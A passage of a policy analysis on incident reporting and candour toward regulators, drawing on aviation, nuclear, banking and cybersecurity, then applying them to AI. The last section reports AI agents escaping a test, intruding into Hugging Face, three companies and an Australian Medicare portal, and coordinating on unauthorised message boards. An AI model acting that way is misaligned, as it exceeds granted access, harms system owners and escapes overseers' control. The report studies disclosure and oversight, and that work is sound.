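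It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to the immunity, because the duty to report took effect on the same day, along with new forms, new categories of event and a campaign in which investigators explained the scheme to controllers. The duty alone might have produced many of the reports. It is less likely to have produced reports of embarrassing events that nobody else saw, because the duty is hardest to enforce in those cases.

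The falls in reporting are easier to interpret than the rises, because less happened at once. When Danish reports halved after 1997, the only change was that journalists were more likely to read them; penalties stayed the same. In the Netherlands, reports fell after a prosecution. In 1998 the crew of a Delta airliner at Amsterdam abandoned their take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors later charged three controllers, and the court found fault with them but imposed no punishment. Controllers' reports still fell by 50%, Moxon reported in FlightGlobal, and the head of the Dutch air traffic service said that it was still suffering the effects. Christensen and the Dutch official are not neutral witnesses, because both wanted legal protection for people who file reports, but they describe large drops after identifiable events.

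A regulator's promise of leniency seems to reassure people less than a statute does. New Zealand's aviation authority tried to act only against recklessness and kept its safety investigations apart from its law enforcement. Yet it told the Global Aviation Information Network that many people in the industry still hesitated to report, because the country's aviation act made carelessness an offence. The Danish law binds whoever holds the job, so its protection doesn't end when a lenient official leaves.

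### What the number of reports can't show

People don't decide at random whether to report. A pilot who knows that radar recorded a mistake has more reason to want NASA's receipt than one whose mistake left no trace. Errors that others can detect are therefore probably overrepresented in ASRS. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it demonstrably isn't. According to FlightGlobal, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol found that most of the reports in its voluntary scheme came from pilots, and its experts worried that controllers at some companies feared their employers or the courts.

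Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret as changes in safety. In autumn 2002 the Danish authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Christensen reads the decline as an improvement, and it may well be one. But the earlier increase probably happened because the campaign taught pilots what to report, rather than because flying had become twice as dangerous, and the later decline could likewise reflect less willingness to report.

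Safety can improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal reported that a study for Eurocontrol found European air traffic management had become safer in every respect except the reporting and sharing of incidents. American flying has also become far safer since 1976, but engines, training, weather radar and collision warnings all improved over the same period, so nobody can isolate what ASRS contributed. The strongest evidence for reporting systems is the individual hazards that people fixed because of a report. These fixes are good evidence that the reports contained something useful, but they don't establish how many accidents the reports prevented or how much pilots left out.

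### The wall in court

Annex 13 lets a country's judicial authorities release protected records when they think the benefits outweigh the harm. On 28 September 2016 the High Court in London applied that test in two cases involving Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

In the first, a Norfolk coroner was preparing inquests into a 2014 helicopter crash that killed four people, and she ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit recording. The court held that she had no power to do this and that only the High Court could release such a recording. Lord Thomas, the Lord Chief Justice, added that coroners should not normally repeat the AAIB's investigation unless there was credible evidence that it was incomplete, flawed or deficient.

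The other case followed the Shoreham air show of 2015, where a vintage jet crashed onto a road and killed 11 people. Sussex Police, who were investigating the pilot, wanted his statements to the AAIB, the results of tests carried out afterwards, and film from cameras in the cockpit. The court gave them only the film. It thought that releasing the statements would have a serious and obvious chilling effect on people the AAIB interviewed in future, and would be unfair to the pilot because the law had obliged him to answer the investigators' questions. The cameras were there for private and commercial reasons and would have recorded the flight whether or not the pilot trusted the AAIB, so releasing the film was much less likely to discourage anyone from speaking to investigators.

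The distinction between a statement and a recording that exists anyway would be useful for AI. An agent's logs resemble the film, because a developer keeps them for its own purposes. An engineer's explanation of why the test environment had a gap resembles the pilot's statement. A law could let a prosecutor have the logs and still protect the explanation, with little loss of candour. Such a law might give developers a reason to keep fewer logs, unless it also specified which logs they must keep.

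Courts sometimes differ on when to release investigators' evidence. In 2015 a Scottish judge released a cockpit voice recording to prosecutors investigating a helicopter crash off Shetland that had killed four people. Anyone who speaks to an investigator under a balancing test must rely on how a future judge will apply it, which is a weaker assurance than the Danish immunity.

### A "safe space" for hospitals

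England has copied the model for its health service. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, investigates risks to patients but does not assign blame. It can enter hospitals, take documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it is a crime. A statutory "safe space" protects what staff tell it, and an investigator who discloses protected material without authority commits an offence.

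The safe space has exceptions. The body can disclose material when necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations. The government had proposed an exception for coroners, but the House of Lords objected, and the final act requires coroners to apply to the High Court too.

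Groups representing injured patients disliked the idea of a safe space from the start. A nurse may tell an investigator something about a death that the family never hears, and the family may need it more than the health service does. The safe space doesn't remove hospitals' separate duty to be open with patients who suffer harm, but a hospital can only pass on what it knows. The same problem would arise if an AI developer gave a public body a protected account of an intrusion while the company whose systems its model had entered was still trying to work out what happened.

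In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended making the investigators a distinct branch of the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The safe space could legally survive such a move, since Denmark's authority also receives protected reports and enforces rules, but nurses might not trust it. The change would be a rare chance to find out how much staff candour depends on which organisation the investigators belong to when the legal protection stays the same.

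### How well aviation fits AI

Aviation's most impressive figures concern individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA protects a licence and a career, and the airline loses little. An AI developer is a company, and disclosure would still expose it to most of the same losses if a regulator waived the fine.

An airline that finds it has broken a rule usually reports the violation directly to the enforcer, through the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA forgoes a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the agency learns of it, stops it at once, and agrees on a lasting fix. This is a closer model for AI developers than ASRS, and companies do use it. But in March 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft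 carry passengers for days before Southwest had inspected them all. Two other inspectors exposed this, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The airline had been fairly candid, but the FAA had failed to act on the disclosure, which is a risk with any office that values good relations with the companies that report to it.

The nearest equivalent of the pilot is the engineer who watched an agent go wrong. A reporting channel for engineers would need to protect them mainly from their employers, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October suggests. Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Even a small country like Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders when its reporting system began, so removing a name from a report helped hide who had filed it. If only four people at an AI company know about a near miss, their employer can narrow a report down to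 those four even without a name.

Crashes are also hard to hide. An NTSB investigator arrives knowing that something happened, and finds a recorder that the law required the aircraft to carry. An AI near miss is not publicly visible, and the developer decides what to log and how long to keep it, so an investigator with a subpoena may not know what to ask for. An investigation board for AI would therefore need developers to have a legal duty to report incidents and keep records, or it would see only incidents with outside victims.

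Airlines also have more reason to share than AI developers do. They fly the same types of aircraft through the same airspace, so a warning from one is useful to the others, and a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI developers have similar reason to share some incidents, such as a fault in test software that several of them use. They have less reason to share failures in training, because a candid account of one can give away trade secrets.

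NASA's waiver works because the FAA, which could punish the pilot, agreed in advance not to. The Danish immunity works because Parliament bound the prosecutors. The last difference is that the October practices for AI are not backed by any such commitment. The Commerce Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all still act against an American developer that reports a near miss.

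## Candour towards bodies that can punish: nuclear power, banking and cybersecurity

Nuclear power and banking in the United States suggest that companies can be candid even when regulators have the power to fine them or shut them down. Plant operators tell a great deal to a private inspectorate backed by the regulator, and banks talk to the same examiners who can punish them, though almost none of this information reaches the public. The arrangements in cybersecurity are less settled. Within seven years the federal government created a protected channel for voluntary disclosure, a duty to report and an investigating board with no legal powers, but in late 2026 none of the three was secure.

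### The nuclear industry's own inspector

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the owners of America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants and can fine or close them.

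About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced people on loan from other companies. They watch the operators at work, ask why things are done as they are, and give the plant a score. INPO reports the score to the company's chief executive but does not publish it.

INPO can't fine anyone, but it can put some pressure on its members. Chief executives learn at industry meetings how their plants compare with everyone else's. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far better of INPO than of the NRC, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. Devanney traces the industry's sudden interest in inspecting itself to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the owners of all the plants share the cost of a large accident at any one of them.

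Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, and it judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that one more bad accident, at the worst-run plant, could turn the public against every plant owner. That gave well-run companies a reason to put pressure on badly run ones. But Rees thought peer pressure was not enough, and that INPO's inspectors could move a stubborn company because everyone knew the NRC might step in if they failed.

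INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-inspection body, complained for years to Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent its criticisms to the company's directors, and the chief executive soon left. Peer inspection had found the problem early, but it took the regulator's order to make the owner act.

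The NRC's power to punish gives the company a reason to fix a fault before the agency finds it, while INPO's confidentiality gives the employee who knows about the fault a reason to mention it. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its own rules over that period, so the fall can't be credited to INPO alone.

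Oversight by both INPO and the NRC did not guarantee candour either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner layer. If that layer had broken, Lochbaum (2017) writes, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. According to Lochbaum, managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years by then, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors on site. In 2006 the operator accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid, and it paid $28 million. An inspector who can punish may be lied to, as Boeing's regulator was, if the truth would lead to an expensive shutdown.

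### Volunteered and compelled information in court

INPO also collects reports of significant events at the plants, analyses them and sends warnings to the industry. By 1982 it was giving these reports to the NRC too, voluntarily and in confidence. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

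Eight years of litigation followed, ending in 1992 when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The case is unusually useful here because the NRC could have ordered the plants to hand over the same documents. The judges therefore had to consider what the government would lose by compelling disclosures it was already receiving voluntarily.

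The trial judge thought the NRC would lose a good deal if it had to demand the reports, because they would then be delivered "under compulsion in circumstances less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". In 1987 an appeal panel was less sure. It reasoned that releasing the reports would not cut off the supply, because the NRC could always demand them, so the agency had to show that the reports would get worse. Four years later a panel asked for testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

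That testimony might have been the best evidence yet on how secrecy affects candour in a supervised industry. But the full court reheard the case and replaced the panel's test with a rule that made the testimony unnecessary. By seven votes to four, it held that commercial information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

Judge Buckley's majority opinion distinguishes two dangers of publishing what companies tell the government. Publication may make compelled information less reliable, and it may stop companies from volunteering information at all, because people whose confidences an agency has betrayed will probably refuse to cooperate again. The majority called the second danger "a matter of common sense" and cited no study of it. The case is weaker support for a separate AI institute than the trial judge's remark suggests, because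 the majority allowed only that publication could affect the quality of compelled information and never found that compulsion had made anyone less candid. It also upheld secrecy only from the public, since the NRC could read every report and punish the plants.

Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She argued that under the new rule a company could make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and no judge would ask whether the secrecy was reasonable. Officials and companies would be tempted to agree on confidentiality because it was easier for both. The INPO reports would also have shown the public how well the NRC was doing its job, which is the purpose of the act. As a warning, she cited a case about silicone breast implants in which a lower court had ordered the Food and Drug Administration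 to release a manufacturer's animal tests, because the agency could have obtained the same results by compulsion.

Each opinion is persuasive about a different kind of material. The results of an animal test are the same whether the manufacturer volunteers them or is ordered to hand them over, but a technician's account of why a colleague skipped a step may well change if it is compelled. A London court made much the same distinction when it released the Shoreham pilot's cockpit film to the police but withheld his statements.

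The campaigners also alleged that the NRC had been planning far wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority answered that the act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public. If the campaigners were right, the voluntary reports that the court wanted to protect existed because the industry wanted to avoid compulsory ones, which supports Rees.

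The secrecy kept some safety warnings from people living near the plants. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in the early 1990s that the NRC had withheld about 12 public safety notices over two years because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. The two bodies still work closely together. INPO helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an account of American nuclear safety for an international treaty.

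In 2019 the Supreme Court abolished the central distinction in *Critical Mass*, between volunteered and compelled information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper had requested the amount that each shop received from the federal food-stamp programme. The court saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently for the two kinds of information, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. An agency no longer has to show that release would substantially harm the company's competitive position. The court left open whether the assurance is always necessary, and Crowell & Moring notes that several later rulings have not required one.

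Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, objected that the whole point of the act is to give people information they cannot otherwise obtain (The Washington Times, 2019). The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the broader protection might make some firms more willing to supply information.

For AI developers, the ruling weakens one argument against a power to compel disclosure. A federal agency that demanded a developer's incident logs could now refuse to release them to a journalist on much the same grounds as if the developer had offered them voluntarily. This secrecy matters, since the number of Danish aviation reports halved after a disclosure to the press, although penalties had not changed. But the exemption only lets an agency refuse requests from the public. It does not stop a second agency from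 using the information, or a plaintiff from demanding the original documents from the developer.

### Banks and their examiners

In banking, the agency to which a bank discloses its problems can also punish it. Federal examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and deceiving them is a crime. At the largest banks, they work on site throughout the year. They give each bank a rating from 1 to 5 and a list of problems to fix, called "matters requiring attention", neither of which the bank may publish. If the bank does not fix the problems, the same agency can issue a formal order, fine the bank or remove its executives.

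American courts have defended the secrecy of this process with reasoning similar to the argument for a separate AI institute. The bank examination privilege lets the agencies withhold their exchanges with a bank from people who are suing it. The appeals court that decided *Critical Mass* explained why a few weeks before that ruling, in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*. It described supervision as an informal and more or less continuous conversation in which the bank has to be forthcoming and the examiners frank, and said neither would talk as freely if outsiders could read the record later. The privilege protects opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause.

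The court was worried about outside litigants. It assumed that a banker could be open with an official who might fine the bank, as long as the conversation stayed between them. As in Critical Mass, the court asserted this without measuring it. Still, Congress has acted on the same view. Since 2006, a bank that gives its supervisor a privileged memo from its lawyers has kept the privilege against everyone else, which removes a deterrent to disclosure that a promise of leniency would not.

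Banks also have practical reasons to disclose problems. Examiners can read the loan files, so they may find a hidden problem at their next visit. Bankers and examiners expect to deal with each other again, and examiners usually respond to an ordinary weakness by telling the bank to fix it. A bank may still withhold information when a lot of money is at stake. In 2013 a Senate subcommittee reported that JPMorgan Chase had omitted important data about a failing portfolio from its regular reports to examiners while the portfolio was losing billions of dollars. The examiners had access to nearly everything but did not notice the omission in time.

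Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, published a review of the Fed's part in the failure. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks had. In 2021, examiners had found fundamental weaknesses in its plans for coping with a sudden loss of deposits. When its models showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

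Supervisors lowered the bank's ratings in the summer of 2022 and started drafting an agreement that would have required it to improve, but the bank failed about seven months later, before they had finished. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

The review found that the examiners had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, but its harshest criticism concerns problems they had already found and written down. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that Britain's AISI can identify a risk without being able to prevent it. The Federal Reserve could have prevented this one, or at least tried much harder, but it kept talking to the bank instead. A long, confidential working relationship may make this kind of delay more likely, because each further meeting seems reasonable to the people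 in the room and no outsider can see how many there have been.

### Three American attempts in cybersecurity

Companies hit by cyberattacks often know things that would help the next victim. But they may have let the attacker in through carelessness, so a frank report can lead to a lawsuit. Congress and the White House have tried three ways to address this problem.

| | 2015 sharing law | 2022 reporting law | Cyber Safety Review Board |
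|---|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Signs of attacks and ways to block them | Accounts of serious incidents and ransom payments | Evidence about a few major incidents |
| Power to compel | None | A subpoena, which a court can enforce | None |
| Use against the company | No use to regulate its lawful activities | The same bar for reports, but not for what a subpoena produces | Public criticism by name |
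| Position in late 2026 | In force until 11 December, after two lapses | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November | Government dismissed the members in January 2025 |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to the arrangement that supporters of a separate institute want. It lets companies share details of threats with the government and with each other, protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the material from freedom of information requests and preserves legal privilege. No government body, federal or local, may use the material to regulate the lawful activities of the company that supplied it or to bring an enforcement action over them, although officials may use it when writing security rules.

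These are generous terms, but much of what companies share under them is easy to give. An internet address that an attacker used is information about the attacker and reveals very little about the victim's mistakes. Even so, protection from penalties does little to keep companies sharing if the channel is badly run. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The legal protections did not change in that period, and the inspector general gave technical explanations for the fall, including the withdrawal of a large contributor that had concerns about security.

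The protections are also temporary. The law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a free speech provision. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a clause in the House's defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The law expires on the deadline for avoiding another government shutdown, and lawmakers had still not agreed on overall spending levels in the final weeks of this Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot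 Be Cut’*.

The associations say that companies share because the law gives them legal certainty. Figures for how much companies shared just before, during and after the two lapses would be better evidence on that claim than letters from the companies that benefit from the law.

Congress moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting of cyber incidents in 2022, after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline raised doubts about how much the government knew about such attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty will cover about 316,000 organisations, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting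 Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

Companies report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which mostly advises them and does not punish them. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they have only through a report to CISA, and plaintiffs may not use the report as evidence. If a company does not report, CISA can request information and then issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can take the company to court. The protections do not cover information provided under subpoena, so CISA may pass it to prosecutors or a regulator.

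Regulators therefore cannot use facts about a breach against a company that reports them on time, but they can if CISA has to subpoena them. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the penalty after reporting is close to zero, while the penalty after silence is well above it. The likely weakness is the chance of discovery, because CISA can issue a subpoena only if it has some reason to think that an incident took place.

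Nobody can yet say whether CIRCIA works, because CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, which went to the White House for review only on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA until the rule takes effect. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date. Comparing what companies volunteered before the rule took effect with what they report afterwards would come close to the test that AI policy lacks.

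The Cyber Safety Review Board had none of these powers. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. It was modelled loosely on the NTSB, and its members were officials and security experts from private companies. It could request evidence and publish its findings but, unlike the NTSB, could not issue subpoenas.

The board's best-known review is the strongest evidence that a body without legal powers can learn embarrassing facts. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft published an explanation of how they had probably obtained the key. In November it admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would do so. In its report the next month, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's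 security culture inadequate.

Microsoft told a board with no power over it something unfavourable that it had not yet told its customers. But it did so during an inquiry into a well-known attack, and it sells a lot of software to the government, whose officials sat on the board. A smaller company with no federal contracts might have declined to answer. The board's members evidently saw this risk, since the Biden administration asked Congress, without success, to give them subpoena power.

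A body created by executive order is also easy to dissolve. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The NTSB, which Congress established by statute, has outlasted many administrations that disliked its recommendations.

### Punishment held in reserve

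In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite offered a theory of why candour and punishment can coexist. They argued that a regulator should adjust its behaviour to that of the firm. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves to a warning, then to civil penalties, prosecution and finally the loss of the firm's licence. If the firm reforms, the regulator becomes lenient again. They drew this as a pyramid because persuasion, at the base, should resolve most cases and very few should reach the top.

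Their argument assumes that firms have mixed motives. A regulator that starts with punishment insults managers who were trying to do the right thing and teaches them to say as little as possible, but one that can only persuade has no influence over managers who don't care. Having a severe sanction as a last resort lets the regulator start more gently, since both sides know what could follow. The intermediate steps matter as much, because if closing a plant is the only penalty available, nobody believes that the regulator will use it to punish a missing form.

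A simple example shows why repeated contact matters. Suppose a firm gains 3 units from each dealing with a lenient regulator if it is open, and 5 if it conceals a fault. If the regulator discovers the concealment, it becomes strict for good, and the firm gains only 1 from each later dealing. After every dealing there is a 90% chance of another. Openness is worth 30 units in total, while concealment is worth 14 if the regulator always discovers it. But if the regulator discovers only 2% of what the firm hides each time, concealment is worth about 44. Openness and concealment are worth the same when the chance of discovery is about 11%.

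Nuclear plants and banks are probably well above that level for most faults, because inspectors walk through the plants and examiners read the banks' files. The theory fits both industries reasonably well. INPO's visits and the examiners' lists of problems form the base of the pyramid, and the power to close a plant or a bank is at the top. At Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisors failed to do their part, staying near the base while the bank ignored them. The 2022 cyber law creates a short pyramid of a request, a subpoena and a court order, whereas the review board could only make requests.

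Secrecy fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory less well. They feared that a regulator and a firm that met constantly would become too friendly, so they proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring cases. INPO and the bank examiners instead get candour by promising confidentiality, which leaves no outsider to notice when they do too little with what they learn. An AI institute that copied them would face the same choice between candour and outside scrutiny. It could reduce the harm from secrecy by letting a small group of cleared outsiders, such as a parliamentary committee, see the full record.

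The record in these industries is evidence against the claim that people are candid only with bodies that have no power over them. It does not show that such power never discourages candour. Nobody has compared what a bank told its examiner with what it would have told a research institute, and the confidentiality that encourages people to speak also prevents outsiders from measuring how much they disclose.

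The comparison also depends on the regulator being able to respond in proportion to the fault. In June 2026 the federal government had a mild option for AI developers, CAISI's voluntary tests, and a severe one, the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market. It had very little in between, so a developer with a moderately serious fault to report could not tell which to expect.

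## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and what followed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible and had escaped from a cybersecurity test. By the end of September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged incidents, and another OpenAI incident had become public. Some of these disclosures came before any official had asked about the events, and others came after officials had threatened legal action. Their timing is some evidence on whether a possible penalty makes developers less candid.

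Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026). In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had also discovered the activity. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI's alert concerned its own network. But in a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI dated that alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and said its staff connected the two events on 20 July.

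In its later account, published on 26 August, OpenAI also admitted to earlier signs. In late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, fixed several weaknesses and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not understand what the message board meant.

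Until agents reached an outside company, the incident was a near miss that only OpenAI's staff could have reported. If the people with authority to report it never understood its importance, nobody decided to conceal it, and a promise of immunity would have made no difference. Better monitoring and a rule about whom to alert inside the company might have helped.

### Four cases

Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to a letter of 9 September released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off the agents' access, though the claim about June remains an allegation. Blumenthal asked the company when it had found out and why it had not said so.

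Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is closer to candour, because the three companies its models had entered were "unsuspecting", according to Representative Casar's office (*Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). But it came nine days after OpenAI's, when every developer had a new reason to check its own tests.

| Case | Who found it | When the developer knew | Whom it told | Legal duty to report | What followed |
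|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, July | Hugging Face | 20 July, with signs from late May | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July | Unsettled in the EU | Outside investigation, letters from Congress, threat of state action |
| OpenAI agents post on a German website | Outside researchers | By June, the researchers suggest | Nobody, as far as the senator knew | Unclear | Senator's letter, 9 September |
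| Anthropic models enter three companies' systems | Apparently Anthropic | Only afterwards | The public, 30 July | Unclear | Letter from 22 House members |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | By 12 August | The agency that runs the portal, 10 September | None in Australia | Hearing, government review, planned regulator |

Meta also disclosed an incident in August, and in September Google confirmed events that had taken place in May, about four months earlier.

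The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But OpenAI says the model behind most of the intrusion was internal and never went on sale, so the duty may not have applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The AI Office publishes nothing about such reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made one.

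### The email to Services Australia

The Medicare case is the most useful of the four because an Australian senator's request made nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct events. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

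On 1 September Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported on 24 September that the government, rather than OpenAI, had made the breach public.

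OpenAI was fairly frank about the facts in its email. It said that a model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file, that the company had found no sign of access to patients' records, and that its staff could brief the agency and supply evidence. But it presented the email as notice of a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would when reporting a weakness in someone else's server. An official skimming the email could have missed that OpenAI's own agent had carried out the intrusion.

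Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach or asked about it, so the email counts as candour, though it was late and badly addressed. OpenAI also had little to fear from Australian law. The agent had broken no current law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI still waited 29 days after recording the breach to send the email.

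OpenAI's choice of recipient also counts against the idea that developers naturally confide in institutes that cannot penalize them. Australia had such an institute, but it heard about the breach from other officials. The reason may be innocent, since security teams routinely notify the owner of an affected system first. But OpenAI could have copied in the institute when it notified the owner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Welcoming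 a duty is easy in front of annoyed legislators, but it may also be sincere, because a duty that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose.

### What evaluators saw and legislators did not

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outsiders read raw material, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days at OpenAI's premises, questioned nine of its researchers, and worked from about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to make up for gaps in the data. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free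 use of its models.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, so critics have described the period both as 18 days and as a single week. The investigators could not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own network after 13 July, or the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their post, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the post points out.

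Wijk and colleagues had enough access to describe in detail what roughly 1,200 agents had done, but they could say very little about what OpenAI's managers had known. The period covered also left out the weeks that matter most for judging whether the company should have disclosed sooner.

Members of Congress got much less. In a letter published by Casar's office (2026), Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui and 27 other House members asked OpenAI on 10 August to release the incident logs publicly and answer 23 questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring them to reports that it and others had already published, but did not release the logs. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. The Next Web dates OpenAI's reply to 2 September, but Casar's follow-up letter gives 31 August, so the later date is probably when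 his office made the reply public.

OpenAI had not told the members of Congress how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or how it had classified the risk of the models involved. When asked whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, it named none. Anthropic also withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions from a similar group of members, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Representative Casar's office.

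OpenAI was open to evaluators who cannot punish it but closed to politicians. This is weaker evidence for keeping the institute separate from the enforcer than it first appears, because Casar and Matsui could not impose penalties either, or even call a hearing. On the day they wrote to the companies, they and their colleagues asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to have the relevant committees schedule one, in another letter from Representative Casar's office (2026). The Next Web saw no sign at the time that he had acted.

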